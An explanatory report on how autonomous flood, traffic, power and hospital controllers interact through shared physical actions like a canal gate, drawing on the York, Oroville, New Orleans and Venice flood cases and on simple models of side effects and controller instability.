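# Coordinating autonomous controllers of flood, traffic, power and hospital systems that share physical actions

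## Four controllers and one canal gate

Cities run many services with automatic equipment. Pumps start when a tank fills, traffic lights change as vehicles arrive, relays disconnect damaged power lines, and hospital generators start when the mains supply fails. Software now makes a growing share of these decisions, often from live measurements and sometimes from forecasts. Developers usually design this software for a single service. For example, a water authority commissions a program to limit flooding, and a road authority commissions another to limit traffic delays.

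A single canal gate can affect flood control, traffic, power and hospital services. Opening it may send water onto the road that ambulances use, while keeping it closed may let water reach the substation that supplies the hospital. Coordination here means deciding which program may move the gate, what information that decision should rest on, and how much harm to one service is acceptable for a gain in another. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from pairs of systems, simulations and operations that people run.

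A *controller* is software that reads the state of one city system and chooses actions to serve that system's objective. In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated three kinds on one sewer network in eastern China, with seven pumps in two stations. The simplest is a fixed rule that starts a pump when its tank reaches a set level and stops it at a lower one. The second is an optimiser. Every ten minutes it simulates the next half hour, searches for the pump settings that give the least flooding and overflow, and applies the first step. The third is a language-model agent, built around the sort of model that powers chatbots. It reads official rainfall warnings, measurements from 13 points in the network and written operating experience, and it often starts the pumps before the rain arrives. A controller can also be a learned policy, which acquires its behaviour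 by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

### What each controller reads and moves

The four controllers in the running example have the following jobs.

| Controller | Reads | Moves | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Water levels, flows, rainfall and forecasts | Gates, pumps, adjustable weirs | Keep water out of built-up areas |
| Traffic | Vehicle counts and queues | Signal timings, closure signs, barriers | Limit delay and queues |
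| Power | Voltages, currents, breaker positions | Breakers, generator output, load | Keep customers supplied and equipment intact |
| Hospital | Mains supply, generator state, ambulance positions | Generators, circuit switches, ambulance routes | Keep care running and patients arriving |

The hospital row simplifies the most. It merges generator controls and ambulance dispatch, which are commonly separate systems with staff in between, to keep the number of parties at four.

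Even sophisticated flood-control software can take little account of anything but water. *MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2026) models a reservoir network on data from the US Geological Survey and gives each reservoir its own learned controller. The controller uses the local water level, inflow, outflow, weather and water demand, along with a forecast and delayed reports from neighbouring reservoirs, to choose how much water to release down each channel. The design balances four goals, all concerning water: flood safety, water supply, river ecology and operating cost. It doesn't consider the condition of roads or substations downstream, except to the extent that a general weight for populated areas stands in for it.

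A *shared action* is a physical action that changes the results of more than one controller. Moving the canal gate is a shared action even if only the flood controller is connected to the gate's motor, because the gate's position can change the results of all four controllers. The other three controllers also have shared actions. If the power controller disconnects a district, drainage pumps and traffic signals there stop. If the traffic controller closes an underpass, ambulances need another route. If the hospital controller diverts ambulances, they add to the traffic on other roads.

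A *side effect* is a change that a controller's action causes in a system whose objective is not part of the controller's own. For example, the sewer simulation by Tian and colleagues measures success by the total volume of flooding and overflow, so a cubic metre of water at a hospital entrance counts the same as a cubic metre in a park. Side effects can also be beneficial. Opening a gate to relieve the canal may save a substation, but the flood controller's score will not include that benefit.

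Separate ownership makes such omissions likely. In *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems with different owners and unaligned goals will increasingly share roads and power grids, and that conflicts among those goals could cause system-wide failures. Their position paper gives a reason to expect the problem but cannot show how often it occurs.

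### Four kinds of coupling

An action in one system affects another through a *coupling*, a physical, data, geographical or institutional link by which the state of one system changes the other. These four kinds come from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which calls the data kind "cyber" and the institutional kind "logical". Penn State World Campus reprints the definitions for a course on health care delivery, where the concern is that a hospital's weak points may lie in infrastructure that belongs to others.

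*Physical* coupling exists where one system needs a material output of another. The original example is a railway that brings coal to a power station and runs on the station's electricity. A more dangerous example in a city is a drainage pump powered by a substation on low ground. The pump keeps the substation dry, so if either fails, the other can fail too.

*Data* coupling means that a system's state depends on information that arrives over a network. Suppose an ambulance dispatch program plans routes from the road authority's list of closures. If the list is ten minutes old, the program may route an ambulance into a flooded underpass even though every road sensor and vehicle is working.

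*Geographical* coupling needs only proximity. Rinaldi and his co-authors describe a bridge with a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung underneath. Traffic on the bridge doesn't affect the line or the cable, and they don't affect each other, but damage to the bridge can disrupt all three at once. This kind of link will therefore tend not to show up in ordinary operating records, because the systems operate independently until a single event disrupts them together.

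*Institutional* coupling, in the 2001 scheme, covers every mechanism that the other three types leave out. The scheme's example is cheap petrol, which draws holidaymakers onto the highways and causes congestion. An urban example is a standing instruction that sends ambulances to a second hospital once the first stops admitting patients, which fills the roads around the second. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), a research centre at George Mason University, noted that most analyses concentrate on physical and data links, give geography less attention, and should take more account of the logical class. It placed that class alongside the policy, procedural and societal links of other classifications. This report uses "institutional" in that wide sense, to include rules, procedures and the habits of the people who respond to them. A city can create or remove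 such a link by rewriting an instruction, and water gauges and traffic detectors will not register the change.

Rinaldi and his co-authors acknowledged that these classes overlap. A hospital can stand on the same flood plain as the substation that powers it and fall under the same emergency plan.

The 2001 paper defines an interdependency as a link that runs both ways, but mutual dependency in the strict sense seldom occurs, according to *Interdependency*, an entry in CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection. Coupling here therefore includes one-way links. The hospital needs the substation, but the substation would run much the same if the hospital closed. A power controller that looks only at its own network therefore has no operational reason to treat the hospital differently from a warehouse with the same load.

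### What runs automatically today

A computer closes the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam. The barrier's two gates, each 210 metres wide, can shut the Nieuwe Waterweg, the channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for national roads and waterways, operates the barrier. According to its *Maeslant Barrier*, the gates close without human intervention when the forecast water level exceeds 3.0 metres at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, measured from a Dutch reference level close to average sea level.

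Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues (2025) describe the stages leading to that point in *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model for guiding storm surge barrier maintenance*. At a forecast of 2.3 metres the computer switches from "at rest" to "operational", at 2.6 metres the agency calls its team to the site, and at the closing level the gates move. The researchers, several of whom work for Rijkswaterstaat, report that a forecast first passed the closing level in December 2023. Rijkswaterstaat dates the first closure to 2007, so the forecast for that closure was presumably below the closing level.

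Two computer systems share the work. One, known by its Dutch initials BOS, decides whether to close and issues orders. The other, BESW, drives the machinery, and Rijkswaterstaat's *BESW 2030* (2025), a briefing for companies that might replace it, sets out what closing involves:

1. Pumps and valves bring the water in each gate's dock level with the channel, and the dock doors open.
2. The hollow gates float, and a drive moves them out into the channel.
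3. Water fills the gates at a controlled rate, keeping them horizontal, until they settle on the sill.

The system reopens the barrier by running the sequence backwards. Small industrial computers throughout the structure carry out the steps using simple rules such as "if this switch detects a high level, turn on that pump". Staff can watch on screens and intervene through a panel of buttons.

According to CGI, the software company that built BOS, the Dutch government gave a computer this role because analysis had suggested that manual control would limit the barrier's reliability. CGI puts human failure at one decision in every thousand. But CGI supplied the alternative, and error rates depend heavily on the task and the conditions, so the figure is better read as part of the reasoning behind the choice than as a measured comparison. Dutch engineers had earlier put people in charge of the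 Eastern Scheldt barrier. Rijkswaterstaat's *Het beslissysteem van de stormvloedkering Oosterschelde* (1986) describes an arrangement in which a human team gives the orders, a computer assists and checks the team, and a separate emergency system closes the gates if the water rises too high because people have failed.

BESW dates from the late 1990s and reaches the end of its technical life in 2030. Rijkswaterstaat acknowledges that it does not meet current legal requirements on machine safety and cybersecurity, that it is hard to maintain, and that several earlier attempts to procure a successor failed. Anyone who proposes to connect such a controller to three others has to start from the equipment as it is, though these problems do not mean that the barrier will fail to close.

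City drainage uses the same principle on a smaller scale. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Smart Data Infrastructure for Wet Weather Control and Decision Support* (2021), defines real-time control as the continual adjustment of facilities in response to field measurements. Local control uses readings from next to the pump or gate. Regional control adds data from other sites, and global control sets targets for the whole network, typically every 5 to 15 minutes. When a level of control loses something it needs, such as a communication link, a well-designed system automatically drops to the next simpler level. The last fallback is for a person to operate the equipment by hand. EPA judged the technology proven in treatment plants but still relatively uncommon in sewer networks.

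In one of the more ambitious installations, software agents in South Bend, Indiana, have controlled valves on nine sewer lines since 2012 and traded spare pipe capacity among themselves. Staff can override them at any time. The city cut its sewer overflows by about 70 percent between 2008 and 2014, but sensors had been in place since 2008, before the trading began, so not all of the reduction can be attributed to the agents. The agents also all serve one sewer department and divide one resource for one purpose, which is much easier than choosing between draining a street and keeping a hospital reachable.

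A more modest installation at EPA's own headquarters in Washington is closer to the conflict at issue, because one valve serves two conflicting aims. The rainwater tank should be empty before a storm, to reduce the load on the sewers, and full afterwards, to water the grounds. The software releases as much water as the storm is forecast to bring, then shuts the valve before the rain begins. It can easily serve both aims because one owner wrote them into the same program.

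Traffic signals have the longest record of wide use. SCOOT and SCATS, which run in cities around the world, use preset logic to adjust signal timings in real time from sensor data (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents*). Researchers have since trained signal controllers to shorten delays and queues, and more recently have built language-model agents that choose signal phases.

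Power networks and hospitals automate in layers. Protective relays open breakers in a fraction of a second, too fast for human approval, while control-room software estimates the network's condition and helps operators plan switching and generation. In a hospital, a transfer switch detects the loss of mains power, starts the generators and moves essential circuits to them. This automation is very limited, since the switch responds to a voltage and its logic includes nothing about a canal.

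Language-model agents are much further from controlling real equipment. Across ten recorded rainfall events, Tian and colleagues' agent cut simulated flooding and overflow by 69.1 to 90.6 percent compared with the fixed rule. The optimiser did better in every event, with cuts of 78.9 to 95.3 percent, but the researchers had given it unlimited computing time and perfect knowledge of the network. The agent had rainfall warnings that the fixed rule lacked, so part of its advantage would be available to any controller that used them. Rewording the agent's instructions without changing their meaning also altered its performance, which is a drawback in a pump controller. The real pumps in that catchment still follow the water-level rule. Han and colleagues likewise describe urban language-model agents as a field in its early stages. Their survey includes a picture of a city whose agents coordinate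 across many services, as an illustration of what such a city might look like.

None of the deployments described above has flood, traffic, power and hospital controllers sharing equipment, and it is unclear whether any city has built such a system. The four-controller city below is therefore hypothetical, though each of its parts has a working counterpart somewhere.

### The canal-gate example

Heavy rain is filling a canal that crosses a city. The flood controller can move a gate that divides the canal into an upper and a lower stretch. A substation that supplies the hospital stands on low ground beside the upper stretch. The main access road to the hospital dips through an underpass beside the lower stretch.

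If the gate stays shut, water backs up in the upper stretch, spills over and reaches the substation. If the gate opens fully, the upper stretch drains and the substation stays dry, but the lower stretch overflows into the underpass and cuts the hospital's access road. Opening the gate halfway sends some water to both places. This helps the flood controller but does little for the other three, because a road under half as much water is still closed, and a substation that takes in some water may fail much as it would with a lot.

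The last option is to open the gate fully, but only after the traffic controller has closed the underpass and the hospital controller has rerouted ambulances and started the generators. The water follows the same course as before, but the road is now empty and the hospital has another way in and another source of power.

A *harm score* rates how much one option harms one system, from 0 for no harm to 100 for loss of function. All the numbers in the table are invented so that different decision methods can be applied to the same case.

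| | Flood | Traffic | Power | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gate shut | 60 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| Open halfway | 40 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Open fully | 10 | 70 | 10 | 90 |
| Open fully after preparation | 12 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| *Safety limit* | 50 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| *Weight* | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Preparation helps the hospital most, reducing its harm from 90 to 30. Traffic benefits less because the underpass is closed either way, so preparation helps only by keeping drivers out of it. Flood and power harm are slightly higher than if the gate opened immediately, because the canal keeps rising while the other controllers prepare.

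The weights are how much each system counts when a decision rule combines all four, and they add up to 1. A *safety limit*, which engineers also call a hard constraint, is a level of harm to one system that no gain elsewhere can justify exceeding. In a real city, somebody would have to defend the weights, limits and scores in public. Errors in real estimates would probably be larger than the five points between the hospital's score of 60 with the gate shut and its score of 65 with the gate half open.

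Options can also be compared without weights or limits. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available option is better for one system without being worse for another. Opening halfway is not Pareto-optimal, because opening fully after preparation gives lower harm in every column: 12 against 40 for flood, 55 against 60 for traffic, 15 against 65 for power and 30 against 65 for the hospital. The other three options are Pareto-optimal, since switching between any two of them helps at least one system and hurts at least one other. If the water is rising too fast to close the underpass and start the generators, the prepared option is no longer available, and opening halfway becomes Pareto-optimal along with the other two remaining options.

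## How a single water-control action reaches roads, power and hospitals

A gate affects other systems by changing a water level, and the level takes time to respond. In a canal or a river basin it follows a simple balance:

rate of rise = (inflow − outflow) ÷ area of the water surface

Moving a gate changes one of the two flows almost at once, and the water level then rises or falls over minutes or hours. Damage comes later and tends to be abrupt, because a substation works normally until water reaches its equipment and then stops. An operator who waits for visible damage has usually waited too long. Leaving a gate alone also has consequences, because the water keeps rising.

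York, Oroville, New Orleans and Venice all have equipment that works this way. People made most of the decisions described below, with help from automatic pumps, remote controls and forecasting software. The cases are good evidence of how an action in one system affects others and of what operators weighed, but they can't show how autonomous controllers would have behaved.

### York: a barrier that needed its own building to stay dry

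The Foss Barrier stands where the River Foss joins the larger River Ouse, just south of York's historic centre. When the Ouse reaches 7.60 metres above the national height datum, staff lower a 16.5-tonne gate across the mouth of the Foss to stop the Ouse from flowing back up it into the city. This takes about four minutes. The closed gate also traps the Foss's own water, so eight electric pumps lift it around the gate and automatically hold the Foss at around 7.5 metres. Their combined capacity is about 30 cubic metres per second, according to *Foss Barrier and Pumping Station* (Dale, 2016), an investigation for the Environment Agency, the public body that manages river flooding in England.

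Staff closed the gate early on 21 December 2015, and the arrangement worked for five days. On 26 December heavy rain sent about 40 cubic metres per second down the Foss, a flow that Dale estimates has a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in any year. All eight pumps were running, but the river behind the gate began to rise, at first by about 7 centimetres an hour and then by about 14 from 11:00.

The water that threatened the pumps came from a service tunnel beneath the pumping station, which carries power cables, control cables and drains. Part of the tunnel had settled, opening a joint that leaked. Staff usually dealt with the leak by removing a sealed cover outside the building and lowering a small pump into the drainage chamber. With the cover off, the Foss reached the height of the opening around noon, and river water ran through the drains into the tunnel and up through openings in the station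 floor. Most of the water probably came in this way.

The site log shows how little time remained. Levels are in metres above the datum.

| Time | Ouse | Foss | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Dec, 13:00 | 8.6 | 8.0 | Water inside the building begins to rise |
| 26 Dec, 18:00 | 8.8 | 8.7 | Staff expect the water to trip the electrics |
| 26 Dec, 18:45 | 8.9 | 8.9 | Pumps off, gate open |
| 26 Dec, 23:00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | Switch room and power system flooded |
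| 28 Dec, 00:45 | 10.1 | 10.1 | Both rivers peak |
| 29 Dec, 00:50 | 9.7 | 9.7 | Gate down again, four pumps working |
| 30 Dec, 19:00 | 8.6 | 7.5 | All eight pumps working |

Staff had two realistic options that evening. They could keep the gate down and pump until the electrics failed, which might have left the gate closed with no pumps and no power to raise it. Or they could raise the gate while they still had power, which would let the Foss drain but give up the defence against the Ouse. They decided to raise it at 18:30. By then the gate was giving almost no protection, because the two rivers were at almost the same height.

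Dale extended the measured levels to estimate what would have happened with the gate shut. The Foss would have kept rising until it spilled over the top, reaching a higher peak about 18 hours earlier. This projection follows the rise recorded with all eight pumps running, so it makes keeping the gate shut, which staff rejected, look better than it might have been. With 40 cubic metres per second arriving and 30 being pumped out, the surplus of 10 raised the river by about 14 centimetres an hour. If a power failure had stopped the pumps, all 40 would have stayed behind the gate. By a rough calculation, the river would then have risen four times as fast, or more than half a metre an hour, until the water spread over more ground.

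The Environment Agency said that raising the gate significantly slowed the rise and gave the emergency services more time to begin evacuating people. The log's figures support this only if the comparison is with a power failure. The Foss rose 1.1 metres in the four and a quarter hours after the gate opened, or about 26 centimetres an hour. That is faster than before the gate opened, but about half the rate roughly calculated for a power failure. The agency was also defending its own decision, and Dale was asked to explain how water entered the building, not to judge whether staff chose correctly. Even so, with the levels equal and the electrics about to fail, it is hard to see what keeping the gate down would have gained.

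Flooding affected more than 600 homes and businesses in York that day, according to the Environment Agency's *Publication of the Foss Barrier investigation report*. The open gate did not cause all of that damage. The agency said that Huntington Road, for instance, had flooded before staff raised the gate. But the loss of power left the city exposed for longer. Crews used a Chinook helicopter to put replacement equipment on the pump-house roof, and York went 54 hours without a working barrier.

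The two depended on each other, like the drainage pump and low-lying substation described earlier, but here both were in one building. Dale recommended sealing the openings between the tunnel and the building, and thought the way to remove the remaining risk was to move the sensitive equipment above flood level. The agency later installed pumps that can move 50 cubic metres per second.

### Oroville: protecting a power plant at the expense of a spillway

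At Oroville Dam in California, concern for the power system influenced how much water its managers released, which contributed to the evacuation of about 188,000 people. The dam has two spillways. The service spillway is a long concrete chute controlled by gates. The emergency spillway is a concrete weir without gates, and when the lake rises above 901 feet, water runs over it and down a natural hillside, which had never happened before February 2017.

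American engineers measure such flows in cubic feet per second (cfs), and 1,000 cfs is about 28 cubic metres per second, close to the full capacity of York's old pumps. On 7 February, part of the chute's concrete floor broke away as operators raised the flow to about 52,500 cfs. They closed the gates and found a large hole. Rain was still filling the lake, so they soon had to choose between sending more water down the broken chute and letting the lake overflow onto the hillside. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), which investigated the incident, reconstructed that choice from interviews, meeting notes and water-level records.

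Using the chute threatened the power system. Rock torn from under the concrete was partly blocking the river below the dam, which raised the water beside the Hyatt Powerplant. Erosion was also spreading towards a transmission tower near the chute. Losing either the plant or the tower would have stopped generation, and so stopped the release of up to about 14,000 cfs through the turbines. The main alternative outlet could pass only about 4,000 cfs. Damage to the power system would therefore have made the water harder to control, when the spillway was already damaged and more winter rain was to come.

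Operations staff and senior executives at the California Department of Water Resources, which owns the dam, generally wanted to protect the plant, even if some water went over the weir. Geologists, dam-safety engineers and the incident commanders on site generally wanted to release as much water down the chute as its condition allowed. Managers looked for a flow large enough to keep the lake below the weir but small enough to spare the plant and tower.

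| Time in February 2017 | Flow down the chute | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9th, 13:16 | 35,000 cfs | Managers decline to go straight to 50,000 |
| 10th, 03:00 | 65,000 cfs | Erosion stays stable during the day |
| 10th, after 19:05 | 55,000 cfs | Managers cut the release |
| 11th, 07:00 to 08:00 | 55,000 cfs | The lake passes the weir |
| 12th, 15:35 to 15:44 | Increasing | Operators open the gates further; authorities order the evacuation |
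| 12th, 19:00 | 100,000 cfs | The weir stops overflowing an hour later |

The cut on the evening of 10 February, from 65,000 to 55,000 cfs, raised the lake's forecast peak from 899.5 feet to 900.7 feet, only about 9 centimetres below the weir. Managers knew the forecast was uncertain but worked from its single best estimate. The lake reached about 902.6 feet, and some 12,500 cfs poured over the weir. The water eroded channels in the hillside, and these advanced back towards the weir so quickly that staff feared they could undermine it within two to four hours.

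The danger to the power plant, which was the managers' greatest fear, seems to have been receding already when they cut the release. According to river records, the water beside the plant had peaked less than two feet below the level that would flood it, then fallen for 11 hours. Several people involved were surprised to learn this from the Independent Forensic Team. Using the emergency spillway was also risky for the power system, because erosion on the hillside could send more debris into the river and, in the opinion of the electricity company PG&E, bring down the tower.

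When the river later reached 100,000 cfs, it rose more than two feet above the plant's normal flood level, but sandbags and improvised covers kept the water out. These preparations had raised the level at which harm would begin, as in the canal-gate example. Managers had also overestimated how hard the tower would be to replace. Federal regulators had heard that losing it would mean a six-month outage, but another utility planned for such repairs to take between a few days and two weeks. The department learned only after the incident that a training facility in California had a suitable spare.

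The investigators concluded that following the civil engineers' and geologists' advice would most likely have kept the lake below the weir and avoided the evacuation, though they acknowledged that this was a judgement in hindsight. They found no sign that anyone had warned the decision-makers of erosion on the scale that occurred, and they accepted that a flooded plant would have restricted water deliveries and harmed river life for months. The managers' mistake was to treat the risk from the hillside as smaller because it had been described only vaguely, while the harm to the plant had been described in detail.

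Delay made the trade-off worse because water kept collecting in the lake while managers held back the release, so keeping the lake below the weir would require a larger release later. The final flow of 100,000 cfs was nearly double the rate they had chosen as cautious.

### New Orleans: closing the canals to a storm surge

New Orleans has to drain rainwater through the same openings where it must keep out the sea. Pumps run by the Sewerage and Water Board of New Orleans lift much of the city's rainwater into three canals, which carry it north between raised floodwalls to Lake Pontchartrain. The longest, at London Avenue, runs 15,000 feet (about 4.6 kilometres), according to the board's *Permanent Canal Closures & Pumps (PCCP)*. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the lake surged up the canals and some of the walls gave way. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds much of the country's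 flood protection, then put gates at the canal mouths.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' rule for the first, temporary gates was that staff would close them when a surge threatened to push a canal above its maximum operating level. Staff would also start a second set of pumps at the lakefront to move rainwater past the gates. While the gates are closed, the canal can't drain freely into the lake, so the lakefront pumps have to remove the water that the city's pumps put in. If they can't keep up, the canal rises towards the level that its walls can safely hold, and the city has to slow its pumps and leave rainwater in the streets.

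In a storm, operators can leave the gates open and risk a breach, close them and keep the lakefront pumps in balance with the city's, or close them and limit the city's pumping. The permanent lakefront stations, which the Corps completed in December 2017, were large enough on paper to make the second option the normal one. According to the Flood Protection Authority's *The Permanent Canal Closures and Pumps (PCCP)* (2021), the lakefront pumps can move 12,600 cfs at the 17th Street canal, 2,500 more than the city can send them, and 9,000 cfs at London Avenue, 1,000 more than the city can send. Closing the gates therefore doesn't have to restrict drainage at either canal, as long as enough pumps, generators and controls are working.

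An early success came during Hurricane Gustav. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2008) reported that it closed the gates at 17th Street and London Avenue on 1 September 2008, kept the canals below their safe levels of 6 and 5 feet respectively, and let the city pump without restriction.

Things went less well during Hurricane Isaac in August 2012. The remote-control system for the lakefront pumps at 17th Street failed during the heaviest rain, according to *Isaac in New Orleans* (2012), a local blog post that drew on newspaper and television reports. The Corps could not start some of its pumps, so it held back the city's pumps to keep the canal below its limit. *Isaac* (2013), a later post on the same blog, added that the Corps's water-level gauges along the canal were unreliable that day, although one of the city's gauges still worked. A personal blog is weaker evidence than an official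 inquiry, but if its account is right, a control fault at the lakefront restricted drainage for streets miles away, where the city's own pumps may have been working properly.

In 2023, one of the six lakefront pumps at London Avenue was out of service because of corrosion. This left 7,200 cfs of capacity, less than the maximum city discharge of 7,980 cfs, according to a briefing to Louisiana's coastal protection board (Jones, 2023). The remaining capacity was still well above the 5,211 cfs needed for rain expected once in ten years. To cover the gap, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers and the Navy installed 34 temporary pumps with a combined capacity of 1,000 cfs.

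The balance equation shows how fast such a gap could raise the water. If the London Avenue canal averages 150 feet wide, an assumed figure, and the city pumps at full capacity, a shortfall of 780 cfs would raise the water by about 15 inches (38 centimetres) an hour. That is slow enough for operators to coordinate by telephone. Under the same assumptions, the water would rise a foot about every five minutes if every lakefront pump stopped. A flood controller that couldn't reach the city's pumps within those minutes would have no good option, because reopening the gates would let in the surge.

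Separate organisations still run the gates and drain the streets. A 2018 agreement made the Flood Protection Authority responsible for the permanent gates and lakefront pumps. The Sewerage and Water Board runs the city's pumps, shares their live data and pays half the cost of operating and maintaining the lakefront stations. The two sets of pumps are physically linked, and coordinating them now depends on the shared data and the agreement.

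### Venice: a forecast decides between the city and the port

Venice's MOSE barrier has rows of hinged gates on the seabed at the three inlets between the lagoon and the Adriatic. Operators raise the gates by blowing compressed air into them. The raised gates protect the city by holding back the tide, but they also block the shipping channels and interrupt port traffic. Unlike the harm to the substation in the canal-gate example, this harm is immediate and certain, even if the high tide never arrives.

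Operators must decide whether to close a flood barrier before the tide arrives, so they compare a forecast with a set threshold, as the computer does at the Maeslant barrier. In Venice in December 2020, the forecast stayed below the threshold then in force, so operators followed the rule and left the gates down. The tide rose higher than forecast, and the open barrier let it flood the city. A lower threshold would prevent more floods like this, but it would also stop ships for tides that turned out to be harmless.

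Forecasters have a standard way to express this trade-off. If closing costs *C*, an avoidable flood costs *L*, and the chance of a flood is *p*, closing is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, which is the same as *p* exceeding *C* ÷ *L*. If, hypothetically, a flood costs 20 times as much as a closure, operators should close whenever the chance of a flood is above 5 percent. A rule that compares only the most likely water level with a threshold can fail to call for closure even when the chance of a flood is 30 percent, because the most likely outcome may still be a dry city.

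Oroville's managers made much the same error when they relied on a forecast that the water would peak 9 centimetres below the weir. The calculation also requires putting the port's losses and the city's losses on one scale, and a port operator would probably choose different values for *C* and *L* than a shopkeeper on St Mark's Square would.

### Two routes to a hospital

Water can impair a hospital without entering it, by cutting off its electricity or its roads. In December 2015, three weeks before the York flood, the River Lune flooded a substation during Storm Desmond and cut power to Lancaster, in north-west England, and the surrounding area. The Royal Lancaster Infirmary kept working on its own generators. The outage shows how much damage can follow once water reaches one low-lying site, but not what a flood controller might have done differently, because no gate movement caused it.

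Engineers at a flooding substation face a choice like the one at York. They can switch it off early, which cuts power to customers but may save the equipment, or keep it running and risk a longer outage. A long outage is much worse for a hospital than a short one because its generators need fuel. Fuel usually arrives by road, so a manageable power loss can become dangerous if the flood also blocks the access route.

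Researchers study the loss of road access by combining flood maps with road maps. A typical model starts with ambulance stations and normal driving times, removes every stretch of road where the water is deeper than a chosen limit, and finds the quickest routes that remain. It then counts how many residents an ambulance can still reach within a target time. The result depends heavily on the depth limit and assumptions about traffic. A model that keeps normal speeds on the open roads tends to overestimate how many residents ambulances can reach, since diverted drivers crowd those roads and a power failure may have disabled the traffic signals.

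The canal-gate example shows why access changes so abruptly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ambulance normally reaches the hospital in 6 minutes through the underpass, that the only other route takes 13, and that vehicles can't pass through more than 30 centimetres of water. If the water in the underpass rises from 25 to 35 centimetres, the journey goes from about 6 minutes to 13. Another 10 centimetres would not make it any longer.

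An ambulance's delay depends on when its crew learns of the closure, as well as on the depth of the water. If the crew learns of it only on reaching the water, 4 minutes into the trip, the ambulance has to drive 4 minutes back before starting the 13-minute detour, for a total of 21 minutes. If the traffic controller closes the underpass and the hospital controller changes the route before the gate opens, the trip takes 13 minutes, 8 fewer.

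## Why controllers that each do well alone can do badly together

An ambulance loses eight minutes turning back at a flooded underpass because its crew didn't know it was closed. Better data would prevent that delay, but controllers can also cause harm when each has correct data and chooses the best action for its own system. A controller may leave other systems' losses out of its calculation, or controllers may keep reacting to one another without settling on a stable set of actions. These problems need different remedies, and small models with invented numbers make them easier to tell apart.

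### A loss that the flood controller doesn't count

Let *u* be how far a gate is open, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). The flood loss is (*u* − 1)², which falls to zero as the gate opens. Opening the gate also sends water towards the hospital's access road, which causes the hospital a loss of 2*u*². The flood controller minimises only the flood loss, so it opens the gate fully.

| Gate opening | Flood loss | Hospital loss | Total |
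|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shut) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| 1 (flood controller's choice) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The total, (*u* − 1)² + 2*u*², is lowest where its slope, 6*u* − 2, is zero, which is at an opening of 1/3. The flood controller's choice produces three times that minimum, and even leaving the gate shut would give a lower total. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a more accurate forecast or a faster motor would not change the controller's choice.

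The excess loss grows with the strength of the side effect. If the hospital loses *k* × *u*², the best joint opening is 1 ÷ (1 + *k*), and the flood controller acting alone causes 1 + *k* times the lowest possible total loss. The excess is 200 percent when *k* is 2, but only 10 percent when *k* is 0.1, which may be less than the cost of connecting the two systems.

The flood authority has no reason of its own to accept the joint minimum, because reducing the gate opening from 1 to 1/3 raises its loss from zero to 4/9. Both openings are Pareto-optimal, so preferring the smaller one means deciding that a unit of flood loss matters as much as a unit of hospital loss. The smooth curves also make compromise look easier than it often is. In the canal-gate example, opening the gate halfway does poorly because roads and substations fail abruptly.

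### Two controllers that never settle

Now suppose that two gates relieve neighbouring stretches of a canal, and each has its own controller. Their openings are *u* and *v*. Each controller wants exactly one unit of relief for its own stretch. Its own gate supplies one unit when fully open, and the neighbour's gate supplies *a* units, so *a* measures the strength of the coupling. The first controller minimises (*u* + *av* − 1)² and the second minimises (*v* + *au* − 1)². Their best responses are:

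*u* = 1 − *av*

*v* = 1 − *au*

Each controller subtracts the relief it already gets from its neighbour. If both gates open to 1 ÷ (1 + *a*), both controllers meet their targets exactly and the total loss is zero. Their targets don't conflict at that point, but the controllers still have to reach it.

Suppose both gates start shut, and both controllers recalculate at the same moment from the other's last setting. The gates then always have the same opening as each other:

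| Round | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1.5, no limits | *a* = 1.5, real gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.625 | −1.625 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 3.438 | 1 |
| Target | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each round multiplies the error, the distance from the target, by −*a*. With *a* = 0.5 the error halves and changes sign, so the gates settle at 2/3. With *a* = 1.5 the error grows by half each time. A real gate can't open by −0.5 or 1.75, so both gates swing between shut and fully open. The total loss alternates between 2 when they are shut and 4.5 when they are fully open, although a loss of zero was possible throughout.

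Taking turns stops the swinging, but the result favors whichever controller moves first. The first controller opens its gate fully, and the second calculates −0.5 and keeps its gate shut. Neither can then reduce its loss by moving its gate. The first has no loss, while the second receives 1.5 units of relief instead of one and has a loss of 0.25.

Moving only halfway to the calculated setting each round doesn't reliably help either. It works if the two gates start at exactly the same opening, but any difference between them grows by a quarter every round until one gate reaches the end of its travel.

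A coupling of 1.5 means that the neighbour's gate affects a stretch of canal more than the stretch's own gate does. Engineers can often avoid this by giving each gate to the controller whose results it affects most. But weaker couplings add up. With four such controllers, each affected by three others, the error is multiplied by −3*a*, so a coupling of 0.5, which is harmless between two controllers, produces the same swings as in the right-hand column. Half steps would stop the swings in that case. A pair of controllers that passed every test together could still become unstable when a city connected two more.

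### Why exchanging plans is not enough

Engineers have studied this problem in chemical plants, where heat and material flow between units with separate controllers. Their standard tool is *model predictive control*, which the sewer optimiser described earlier also uses. The controller plans a series of steps, applies only the first, and then plans again. In the distributed form, several controllers each run part of a plant this way.

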